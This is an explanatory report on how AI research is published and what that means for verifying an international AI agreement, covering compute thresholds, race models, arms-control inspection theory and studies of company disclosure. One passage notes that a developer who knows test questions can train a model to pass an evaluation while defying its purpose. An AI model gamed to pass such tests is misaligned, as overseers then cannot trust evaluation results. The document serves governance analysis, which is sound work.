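# Publication practice, unpublished AI research and the verification of an international AI agreement

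## How AI research is published, and what an agreement would have to check

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers at universities and companies have long posted their methods online, often with the code and sometimes with a finished model that anyone can download. Most of this work is free to read, but publication has always been voluntary. A company that finds a better way to train a model may publish it, patent it, sell access to the result or keep it secret. The few companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, released or not) disclose less about them than they did a few years ago.

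Unpublished AI research has become a diplomatic matter because governments have begun to discuss managing frontier AI by international agreement. In such agreements, monitoring means collecting information about what the parties are doing. Verification means judging from that information whether a party is keeping to the agreement, and enforcement is what the other parties do when they conclude that it has broken it. Published research is the cheapest source of information for monitoring, but people disagree about how useful it is. Some think the field's open publication norms make progress hard to observe, while others think openness helps observers and secrecy hides progress.

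### How results become public

Researchers publish AI results in six main forms, and in each case they or their employer make the first decision about whether to publish.

| Form | Who decides | Usual timing | What the authors may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper | Authors and employer submit; volunteer reviewers accept or reject | Six months or so from submission to the conference | Code, data, training costs, failed attempts |
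| Preprint | Authors and employer; the hosting site does only light screening | Days after the authors decide to post | The same, with no reviewer to ask for it |
| Technical report | The company | Around a model's release | Model size, training data, training method |
| System card | The company | Around a model's release, sometimes later | Tests it did not run or does not wish to report |
| Company post | The company | Whenever it suits the company | Nearly everything needed to repeat the result |
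| Released weights | The company | With the model's release or some time after | Training data, training code, earlier versions |

A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly, usually on the arXiv website, before or without peer review. A system card is a document in which a company describes a model's abilities, known risks and safety tests. Weights are the trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the company withholds the data and the training code.

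The timings in the table all start from a decision to publish, and outsiders cannot see how long the work existed before that. A company can use a method for two years and then post a preprint that looks new. A model's release date is when customers got it, which may be months after the company's own staff did.

The EU, the US and China now have rules or initiatives under which developers must document what their systems can do, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. The Board adds that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. Reports to regulators also differ from publications because most outsiders never read them.

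### Who is looking

Outsiders differ widely in what they can see. Members of the public can read papers and press coverage and, for the price of a subscription, test what a released model can do. This is considerable access, but it doesn't include unreleased models, which exist inside a company and are not available to the public.

Academic researchers understand the same papers better. They can rerun a published method, examine the inside of an open-weight model and ask former students who now work at the companies what is going on. Some also test commercial models by arrangement. But Harack (2026) explains in *AI Verification* that developers generally give evaluators only "black box" access, which means they can question the model and read its answers but cannot see the training data, algorithms or weights. Evaluators can therefore check claims about how a model behaves, but they have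 to trust the company's claims about how it made the model or how much computing it used.

A company's own government, unlike a professor, can legislate, compel documents and protect employees who come forward, but these powers don't guarantee that it understands what the company is doing. The Washington think tank IFP judges that policymakers are "poorly equipped to measure, understand, and forecast" the automation of AI research, and wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. IFP also warns that faster automation could widen the gap between the models a leading company uses internally and those available to the public, though it calls the resulting risks speculative. For now, much of the American arrangement is voluntary, including the White House accord on AI safety practices that six US companies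 signed on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

A rival state has the same information as the public and no legal power to demand more. It can add to that information through trade and through national technical means, which are ways of monitoring another state without its consent, such as satellites and other intelligence collection. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave an example of what trade can reveal, in remarks carried by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He had seen "a paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200 chip, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips, and he thought the Chinese were "probably many years behind". The US government licenses those sales, so it is well placed to count the orders. But a lack of orders does not show that China is behind,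 because orders would also fall if Chinese chips had become good enough.

An agreement between states has to satisfy the foreign government, which is the worst placed of these observers. Washington's findings about an American company will reassure Beijing only if Beijing has some reason to believe what Washington tells it.

### Three versions of one claim

That open publication should make progress *harder* to see sounds odd, and people who argue it can mean at least three things.

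Publishing AI research is voluntary, so researchers and companies choose what to release. A company has good reasons to publish work that attracts staff and customers, and to hold back work that gives it an edge. This creates what statisticians call a selection effect, in which published work differs systematically from unpublished work. Someone who tracks AI progress through papers sees only the work that was released, and reading more papers does not correct the distortion, because the missing work was withheld deliberately.

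Another is that published methods let a newcomer build a capable system without inventing or announcing anything. A state that wanted a secret programme could take its designs from the open literature, start from somebody else's open weights and publish nothing itself. It would still need chips, electricity and competent engineers.

Finally, where laboratories often leave advances unpublished, the absence of a paper is weak evidence that no advance was made. Suppose an analyst gives even odds that a certain laboratory has made a certain advance, and a year passes without a paper. In a field where laboratories publish 95% of such advances within a year, the analyst should now put the probability at about 5%. In a field where they publish 30%, it falls only to about 41%. (The odds and publication rates are invented, and the results follow from Bayes' rule.)

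An opposing view is that openness makes AI more visible than most strategic technologies. Anyone can pay to use a rival company's newest commercial model, test it and publish the results, whereas no navy can test a rival's newest submarine this way. AI engineers write papers, give talks and change employers, and their companies advertise to attract customers and investors. A foreign intelligence service therefore starts with much more public information about AI than it had about missiles.

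Two of the three versions do not really contradict this. Selection and silence are both complaints about gaps in openness, which fuller publication would shrink. They count against secrecy, or at least against a norm that leaves each company free to choose what to publish. Copying is the only drawback that comes from openness itself, and it applies mainly to followers. Published research can help a secret programme reach the public frontier, but a programme that has moved past it has had to discover something for itself. This is only partly reassuring for an agreement, since a follower may still be capable enough to worry the other parties.

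### What an agreement could limit

The usefulness of publications also depends on what the parties have agreed to limit.

The most discussed candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens, the small pieces of text on which the model trains. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, but outsiders know the number of tokens only if the developer reveals it, so they cannot calculate the training compute from the downloaded model alone.

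A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and reaching some worrying capability takes 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. With chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the forbidden run would occupy 12,000 chips for a little over three months. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method, reduces the training compute needed for a given capability. If the requirement halves every year, then after three years the same capability takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is half the permitted amount and needs 1,500 chips for the same three months. A developer could then reach the capability without breaking the rule. If the improvements had been published, the parties would at least know that the threshold was too high and could lower it, though anyone trying to catch up would also know the methods. If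 a company kept the improvements secret, the other parties would go on enforcing a threshold that no longer protected them.

To check compliance with such a threshold, an inspector must know how many chips a party has, where they are, how fast they run and what they have been used for. These are mostly physical facts, which is why the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers compute one of the most promising things to verify. Large clusters can be detected and measured, few companies own them, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy. The Board also notes that a party could evade the threshold by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction, and says that the more sophisticated on-chip checks would take years to develop and install.

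A limit on capabilities would address people's fears more directly. The parties might agree that no one may build a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The inspector would then have to know that a given model exists, get access to it and trust the test. Published results cover the first two requirements for released models but not for unreleased ones. Harack notes that a developer who knows the test questions in advance can train a model to pass the test while defying its purpose. According to the Board, many properties of frontier models are hard to verify directly, even for the companies that built them.

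Limits on research would be harder still to check. An agreement might ban a particular line of work, or cap how much of their AI research companies hand over to AI. IFP has sketched a version of the cap that would specify which automated research activities would pose severe risks, set thresholds for them, and give companies that cross a threshold incentives to move computing power and staff to safety work or new applications. An inspector would need to know how a company divides its chips between experiments and customers, which projects its people and models are working on, and how much of the work the models do unaided. The agreement would be controlling the unpublished work itself, and a decisive result might be a few lines of code that no satellite could detect.

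Limits on deployment restrict what the parties do with finished models. Public use is easy to observe because customers can see it themselves. Internal deployment, a company's use of an AI model for its own work whether or not the public can use it too, is harder to observe, as is military use. According to Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that no major military operation should start without human involvement. To check that promise, either side would need to see inside the other's command systems, and the AsiaOne report mentions no way to do so.

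### Where diplomacy stands

In July 2026 over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked for the ability to slow down, but not for a slowdown itself. IFP examined the letter at length and found that it was vague about what pacing would involve and gave little specific evidence for its claims, but thought the risks were serious enough to prepare for. The signatories' view is still informative because they can see work that people outside the companies cannot.

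The Paris Call of 9 November is the fullest text so far. The developers who signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build shutdown mechanisms that also cover training and internal use. All the signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations in a standard format. The wording leaves open to whom developers disclose, how soon, whether unreleased models count, and who judges what is sensitive. "Competent national authorities" are responsible for oversight, supported by independent evaluators, so foreign governments gain no inspection rights. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the same sentence in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms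 sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth.

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, lists nine heads of state or government and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It does not list the United States, China, Google or Meta. Two weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron put the total at 18 national leaders and 11 leaders of AI companies, according to allAfrica (2026).

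Macron was addressing a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres used the same summit, on 23 November, to urge member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, common approaches to testing and basic transparency requirements. At the Security Council the next day, he went a little further and called for common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Verifying risks is a different task from verifying that a state has complied with an agreement. Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

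The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, are talking mainly to each other. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Xi urged safety coordination, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

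## What formal models and arguments say about openness and secrecy

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would keep reading the other's papers and would eventually have to decide what it means when a laboratory publishes nothing. The laboratory might be hiding a forbidden project, but it might also have nothing to report or a company policy against publishing.

### What silence reveals

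How suspicious an analyst should be of a laboratory that publishes nothing depends mostly on how many innocent laboratories also publish nothing. In an invented example, 5% of 1,000 laboratories have a covert project, and 90% of those publish nothing about the field in question. If 10% of the innocent laboratories are also silent, there are 45 silent laboratories with a covert project and 95 without one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then raises the estimate that a silent laboratory has a covert project from 5% to 45/140, or about 32%. If 80% of the innocent laboratories are silent, 760 silent laboratories have no covert project, and the estimate rises only to about 5.6%.

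The guilty laboratories behave identically in both cases, but in the secretive field the innocent ones have become secretive too, and this is enough to hide the guilty ones. An inspectorate visiting every silent laboratory would have to make 140 visits in the open field and 805 in the secretive one to find the same 45 projects. In 1942 a Soviet physicist could draw a conclusion from the disappearance of American papers on nuclear fission because such papers had been common until then.

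In the earlier example, a year without a paper made it less likely that a laboratory had achieved an advance, because the analyst assumed that the laboratory was following its field's normal publication practice. Here the question is whether the laboratory has stopped following that practice. A real analyst has to consider both the possibility that it has made no advance and the possibility that it has stopped publishing as usual. A lack of papers is weaker evidence for either as the field becomes more secretive.

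A state can lower the share of covert laboratories that fall silent from 90% by letting staff on a covert project keep publishing about something harmless. If only 10% fell silent, silence in the open field would leave the estimate at 5%. The method therefore works best against careless states and against projects so large that they take on everyone who used to write papers.

Laboratories with no violation to hide also withhold findings, often because of competitors. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds solid evidence that its AI has a dangerous ability. The laboratory can publish a warning, so that others can protect their systems, or keep quiet. The warning proves only that the danger exists, but more advanced projects find more dangers, so a rival that reads it may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up. A more advanced laboratory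 has more to lose if a rival speeds up, so in the model it warns less often.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose advanced laboratories find 60% of the dangers. Publishing a warning adds 2 to its author's payoff, and preparing it subtracts between 0 and 10. If a rival speeds up in response, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and any other laboratory loses 1. Speeding up is worthwhile for the rival only if there is at least a 50% chance that the author is advanced. By Ding's formulas, about 14 dangers in 100 then lead to a warning, advanced laboratories write half of the warnings, and the rival speeds up after 29% of them. If a subsidy doubles the benefit of publishing, the number of warnings doubles to about 27 and the rival speeds up after 57% of them, but advanced laboratories still write exactly half. An observer who counted the warnings and checked who wrote them would not detect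 that the rival was speeding up more often. Ding finds that adding a confidential channel to the public one can sharply reduce how often the rival speeds up.

This depends on the rival believing that it can catch up. If the lead is too large, news of it discourages the rival, so leaders have a reason to advertise it.

### Racing with and without knowledge of rivals

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had raised a more general worry about information a decade earlier in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its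 AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it does not care who wins. A high µ means skill decides who wins and skimping on safety gains little.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety the teams choose when each makes its best response to the others, a situation that game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. They did this for teams that know nobody's capability (even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

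| Setting | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks, but the most capable team always wins. The winner therefore takes risks only if every team is weak, which becomes rare as µ grows.

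When everyone's capability is public, the gap between the top two teams determines the risk. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by setting its own safety below s − 0.3, and its expected gain is then roughly s − 0.3. Losing would give it (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1 losing is worth nothing, so the runner-up will try to overtake unless s is 0.3 or less. The leader therefore accepts a 70% chance of disaster, however capable the two teams are. In general, the leader's safety is the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Two strong teams can be as close together as two weak ones, which is why public knowledge is more dangerous in the table's top row.

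The bottom row shows the opposite. With less enmity, a modest gap is enough to make the runner-up give up, and the teams are safer if they know about the gap. With five teams, the difference almost disappears. The column with no knowledge is the safest throughout. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who did not know how hard the problem was, but it fits poorly for a company that already has a frontier model and can test it. For an agreement, the useful comparison is between the other two columns, and neither is always safer.

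*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of this structure but adds luck, so the better performer of the two competing states no longer wins for certain. If k₁ and k₂ are the states' capabilities minus their safety levels, the first state wins with probability exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)), where m is the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the results for public knowledge approach those of the older model.

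Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the effect of public knowledge on risk depends on how much luck affects the race. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when m is above about 6, and safer when m is lower and luck matters more. Two states that learn they are close still have a reason to cut corners, but they gain less by it when luck may decide the race. States also sometimes learn that they are far apart, and then the weaker one has little reason to gamble, though it might gamble if it did not know how far ahead its rival was.

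Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and high near the end. If they are right, states should share information about capabilities early on and become more careful about sharing it as development nears its end, which is roughly when an inspectorate would most want it.

The historical cases in the article are less persuasive than its model. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of missiles it did not have, and the US Air Force, believing it was far behind, hurried to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible openness might have prevented the build-up. But by their own figures, most of the build-up came after the United States learned in 1961 that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles. The United States had 40 that year and over 1,000 by 1965.

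Neither race model includes an agreement. Each side chooses its safety level once and cannot change it after seeing what the other has done. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can react to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between zero and full. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold themselves to the pace of safety research without a government forcing them to. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

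Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide new capabilities for a fixed time before release, and find that restraint becomes harder to sustain because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival responds. Suppose both firms are keeping to the pace of safety research, which is 40% of full speed. A firm that secretly races for six months gains a lead equal to 3.6 months of full-speed progress. If its rival found out after one month, the lead would be 0.6 months.

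So knowledge of a rival is dangerous when the only possible response is to race harder, but useful when each side can slow down on condition that the other does too. An agreement is meant to create the second situation, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide to verification. Its assumptions are optimistic, though, because its firms eventually see each other's capabilities exactly and never raise a false alarm. Armstrong and colleagues also qualified their recommendation of secrecy, noting that it can interfere with building trust and so make agreements harder to reach.

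### Which kind of openness

In these race models, information means knowledge of capabilities, and the models don't include the publication of algorithms. Bostrom's 2017 article *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* examines each kind of openness separately. The right-hand column of the table below extends the analysis to monitoring, which Bostrom mentions only briefly.

| What a developer discloses | Bostrom's judgement | Use to an outside monitor |
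|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Probably speeds progress a little, and brings competitors closer together | Helps in estimating how much computing a given capability requires |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed: helps society prepare, but may intensify a race | Shows which models exist and what they can do |
| Safety methods | Good, if they reveal little else | Suggests which precautions and tests to ask about |
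| Goals, plans and governance | Generally welcome, because it can build trust | Suggests where to look, though a developer can misstate its plans |

Bostrom's main objection to open science and code is that they remove the leading developer's ability to pause without being overtaken. If an advanced AI needs six months of safety work after everything else is finished, a developer with a year's lead can do that work and still come first, while one with a two-month lead may lose to a less careful competitor. Open methods shorten leads because competitors then differ mainly in computing power and data.

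When everyone uses the same methods, an inspector can judge fairly well what a party can build by counting its chips. But more parties can then build the same systems, so the inspector has more places to visit. Secret methods leave fewer parties at the frontier, but a chip count can badly underestimate what one of them can build.

Openness about capabilities gives governments foresight, and Bostrom points out that it does not require openness about technical details. A treaty could therefore require companies to report what their unreleased models can do, which is what a monitor most needs to know, and let them keep secret the training methods that competitors would most like to copy. Bostrom also suggests that a trusted neutral third party might monitor progress at different organisations, which would keep the reports away from competitors. That matters if Ding is right that news of an advance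 can prompt competitors to try to catch up even when it contains nothing they can copy.

The proposal works only if a report on capabilities reveals little about methods. Bostrom proposes separating different kinds of openness only if this is possible, and does not estimate how much information about methods would be revealed.

When the article appeared, most leading developers still published freely. Bostrom thought this did little harm, since the information would probably have spread anyway before the last stages of the race, and a developer could become less open later. But he also warned that openness a company can reverse does not commit it to sharing the benefits of AI. The leading companies have since become more secretive, and an agreement that relied on their voluntary publications would have had the same weakness, because they could choose to publish less.

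### When proof of compliance exposes a weakness

Mandatory access would solve that problem, but inspectors would learn more than whether a state is complying. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse inspections for this reason. Arms control agreements are rare even though one that preserved the balance of power would spare both sides the expense of an arms race. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

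In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. An agreement saves both of them the cost of arms or war, and the watching state can offer some of that saving as a reward for compliance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward is worth 10, an attempt to arm costs 1 and has a 10% chance of success, and success is worth 60 more than being caught. If future gains are not discounted, cheating has an expected gain of 5, so deterring it requires at least a 50% chance of losing the reward. Successful arming is always revealed, which provides 10 percentage points of that chance. To provide the other 40, inspectors must catch at least 44% of the attempts that have not yet succeeded. If success were worth 100, they would have to catch 89%.

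Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Their security requirement sets a maximum. The watching state must not learn so much from its access that it would do better to attack, or to arm itself, than to keep the agreement. If the maximum in this example corresponded to a 70% detection rate, the two states could agree when cheating was worth 60 but not when it was worth 100. If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would be possible in the model however tempting it was to cheat.

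Coe and Vaynman find the problem in several negotiations. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown how low its stocks had fallen. In Iraq in the 1990s, the office that concealed Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Inspectors could not establish that the office was hiding nothing without learning how it protected him. The negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles avoided the problem in two ways. They gave up the idea of inspections anywhere at any time, and the Americans devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

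The archives behind these cases are good evidence that governments worried about exposure, but weaker evidence that exposure, rather than another disagreement, stopped a given agreement. The Soviet records are also sparse. Coe and Vaynman also expect inspections to harm open societies less, because inspectors can reveal only what is still secret.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, applies the argument to AI. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a compute threshold. The agreement would give each side warning of the other's progress without limiting either. To check a declaration, inspectors might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. But the same chips may also serve customers, intelligence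 agencies and the armed forces. Inspectors could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

An analyst who compared even bare summaries with satellite images, job advertisements and published papers might be able to work out the timing of a laboratory's experiments. AI makes such comparisons easier. Coe and Vaynman say better sensors help ease the trade-off, because a state that can see enough from outside does not need to be let in. Daley thinks this account is incomplete. A government that fears what others could infer from its data will hand over less of it, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country will use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which will make the government more fearful.

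As a remedy, Daley proposes "filterability", which means that inspections should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Privacy-preserving checks on chips might do part of this, but Daley says that whether they would withstand a hostile state is conjecture.

Daley describes the analogy with arms control as "methodological, not strategic". The analogy raises good questions about what inspectors must see and what else they will learn, but it does not show that the rivals have a reason to agree. Some Cold War treaties rested partly on both sides accepting parity and their own vulnerability. If a lead in AI brought lasting dominance, the leader would gain nothing by giving warning of it. Daley assumes that the rivals share an interest in warning and does not try to prove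 it. The two-country agreement also leaves out other states that host chips. A compute threshold will not work forever, since some models gain abilities by using more computing power when they run, without further training.

### Numbers that nobody has measured

Whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities depends on how hostile they are to each other and on how decisive a small lead would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is hard to quantify. They propose inferring it from how certain the participants sound about rapid progress, but warn that hype can also make people sound certain.

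In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms restrain themselves only if the risk of disaster is high enough, and nobody can estimate that risk from experience. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the amount of inspection needed depends on how much a successful cheat would gain. For frontier AI, guesses about that gain range from a few months of commercial advantage to the lasting dominance that Daley considers possible. Satellites and trade records might be enough if the gain is a few months' advantage, but no tolerable inspection would be enough if it is lasting dominance.

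Other conclusions depend less on the assumptions. In both race models, more enmity never makes the race safer, whatever the teams know. In the Bayesian example, the chance that a silent laboratory has a covert project falls as more innocent laboratories stop publishing, whatever numbers are used. Outsiders can begin to estimate how common innocent silence is by comparing what companies publish with what they are known to have built.

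## Studies of what AI companies publish and disclose

Companies built 87 of the 95 notable AI models that appeared in 2025, and universities working alone built one. Papers give nearly the reverse picture. Among the 2024 papers whose authors' employers are known, about 68% came from universities and 11% from companies. Both comparisons are in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, the yearly report of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. (Epoch AI, a research group, chooses which models count as notable, so the list is not a census.)

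Someone who follows AI through papers is therefore mostly reading work by people who do not build frontier models. The same chapter gives a rough idea of how often developers withhold information for innocent reasons. Developers released 80 of the 95 models (84%) without the code that trained them. If 84% of innocent developers withhold this code, and every developer with a covert project does too, then missing code should raise the 5% suspicion in the earlier example to only 5.9%.

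### A more open literature

Published AI research has become much easier to check. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this change. The researchers collected the 56,800 papers that five leading conferences published between 2014 and 2024 and set aside the 8% that were purely theoretical. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer a list of questions from the text of each paper, such as whether it linked to its code, used a public dataset, described the hardware or had an author who worked for a company. The model had to support each answer with a quotation from the paper. The team refined the questions on 400 papers that earlier researchers had labelled by hand, then labelled 160 more to check the results. The model was right about code in 93% of these 160 papers and about company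 authors in 96%.

The share of papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, while the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%. The tests were generous. A paper counted as having open code if it mentioned a link, whether or not the link worked, and as having open data if it used a well-known public dataset, even if its authors had shared no data of their own. Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of papers another team could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%, assuming that reproduction succeeds for 86% of papers with code and data and for 33% of papers with data alone. Those rates come from an earlier attempt to replicate 22 papers, so the estimate is rough.

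The share of papers with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. From 2018 onwards, company papers usually documented their methods better than academic papers did, which reversed the earlier pattern.

The share of papers that come with code can rise even as companies publish less frontier research. Suppose universities produce 800 studies a year and share the code for 320 of them, while companies produce 200 and share the code for 40. If all of these studies are published, 36% of papers come with code. Suppose the companies then stop publishing 150 of the 160 studies whose code they don't share. Three-quarters of their research is now unpublished, and no additional code has been shared. Yet the share of company papers with code rises from 20% to 80%, and the share of all papers with code rises to 42%.

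Coakley and colleagues offer a cautious version of this as a "possible explanation". The papers companies still submit may be essentially academic research, done by people with academic backgrounds who keep to academic standards. These researchers may share their code because it no longer gives the company an edge, or because sharing it helps the company's reputation. The study covers only published papers, so it cannot show what the companies held back. Company researchers may also simply have become better at documenting their work, as academics did.

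Companies' share of papers can also fall without companies publishing fewer papers. The five conferences published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, so the companies' share would have had to drop by about 45% before their number of papers fell.

### Two other counts

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) and two colleagues at the University of Göttingen identified company involvement by funding rather than by authors' employers. They searched about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 for acknowledgements of company funding. Combined with older data, the results showed that the company-funded share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. They suggest that companies are leaving conferences for quicker and cheaper channels, citing Meta's report on its LLaMA model, which appeared only as a preprint.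 The measure probably misses much company-funded work, since company researchers may see no need to acknowledge their employer's funding. The data also exclude NeurIPS, one of the biggest conferences, and end at about the time ChatGPT was released.

If companies had simply switched from conferences to preprints, their papers should appear on arXiv. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) counted about 127,000 preprints from arXiv's cs.AI (artificial intelligence) category between 2021 and 2025. A language model classified them using the authors' institutions and email addresses, and its classifications matched those of human checkers in 93 of 100 test cases. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

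| Year | Preprints | With a known company author | Share of those with known affiliations | Share after adjusting for unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,520 | 3,257 | 38% | 36% |
| 2022 | 14,805 | 4,008 | 39% | 35% |
| 2023 | 21,847 | 5,842 | 37% | 32% |
| 2024 | 33,061 | 8,314 | 36% | 35% |
| 2025 | 44,832 | 10,035 | 35% | 36% |

About a third of the preprints had no identifiable affiliation. To adjust for this, Maganur and Kejriwal inspected 50 of these papers from each year by hand and assumed that the rest were similar. With samples that small, the 2025 figure in the last column could easily be wrong by five percentage points, so the column shows no clear trend.

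The three studies agree that companies' share of the literature stopped growing in about 2020 or 2021, but they differ on whether it has fallen since. The number of preprints with a company author tripled, so companies have not stopped publishing. But these figures cover every kind of company, and a start-up's paper on warehouse robots counts as much as one from a frontier developer.

Citations are better evidence that important work is going unpublished. According to Stanford HAI, companies produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of the top 100 of 2024. The numbers are small and the lists change as citations build up, but the drop happened while companies' share of notable models was rising.

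Joint papers with universities are another way for knowledge to leave a company. Maganur and Kejriwal compared the number of such papers with the number expected if authors teamed up at random. In most months, the actual number was between 23% and 37% of the expected number. A low figure is unsurprising because researchers don't choose co-authors at random, but the lack of an overall upward trend is more informative. Although AI research grew, university researchers were no more likely to write papers with company staff in 2025 than in 2021.

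### Audits of disclosure

An inspector would want to know what a particular company has disclosed about a particular model, but paper counts cover whole fields. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosures about their flagship models. It used 100 indicators worth one point each: 34 on what went into the model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on how people use it. Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six from public documents, using AI agents to help with the search and checking each item themselves.

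The average score in 2025 was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Part of the fall comes from changes to the Index. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), all of which scored in the bottom half. Harder indicators could explain why Amazon lost two points, Anthropic five and Google six, but they are less likely to account for all of Meta's fall from 60 to 31 or Mistral's from 55 to 18. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOP) but not in 2025.

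The companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how customers use the models and how that use affects society. The compute indicators include the amount used for the final training run, the amount used for the whole project including experiments, the hardware, and how the company divides its computing power among its teams. An inspector enforcing a compute threshold would need most of this information. Electricity figures could have served as a check on reported compute, but ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about energy, water or carbon emissions.

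Companies disclosed more about capabilities, since most publish test results. But Wan and colleagues found that outsiders often could not repeat the tests. They also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, an overlap that makes a model look more capable than it is.

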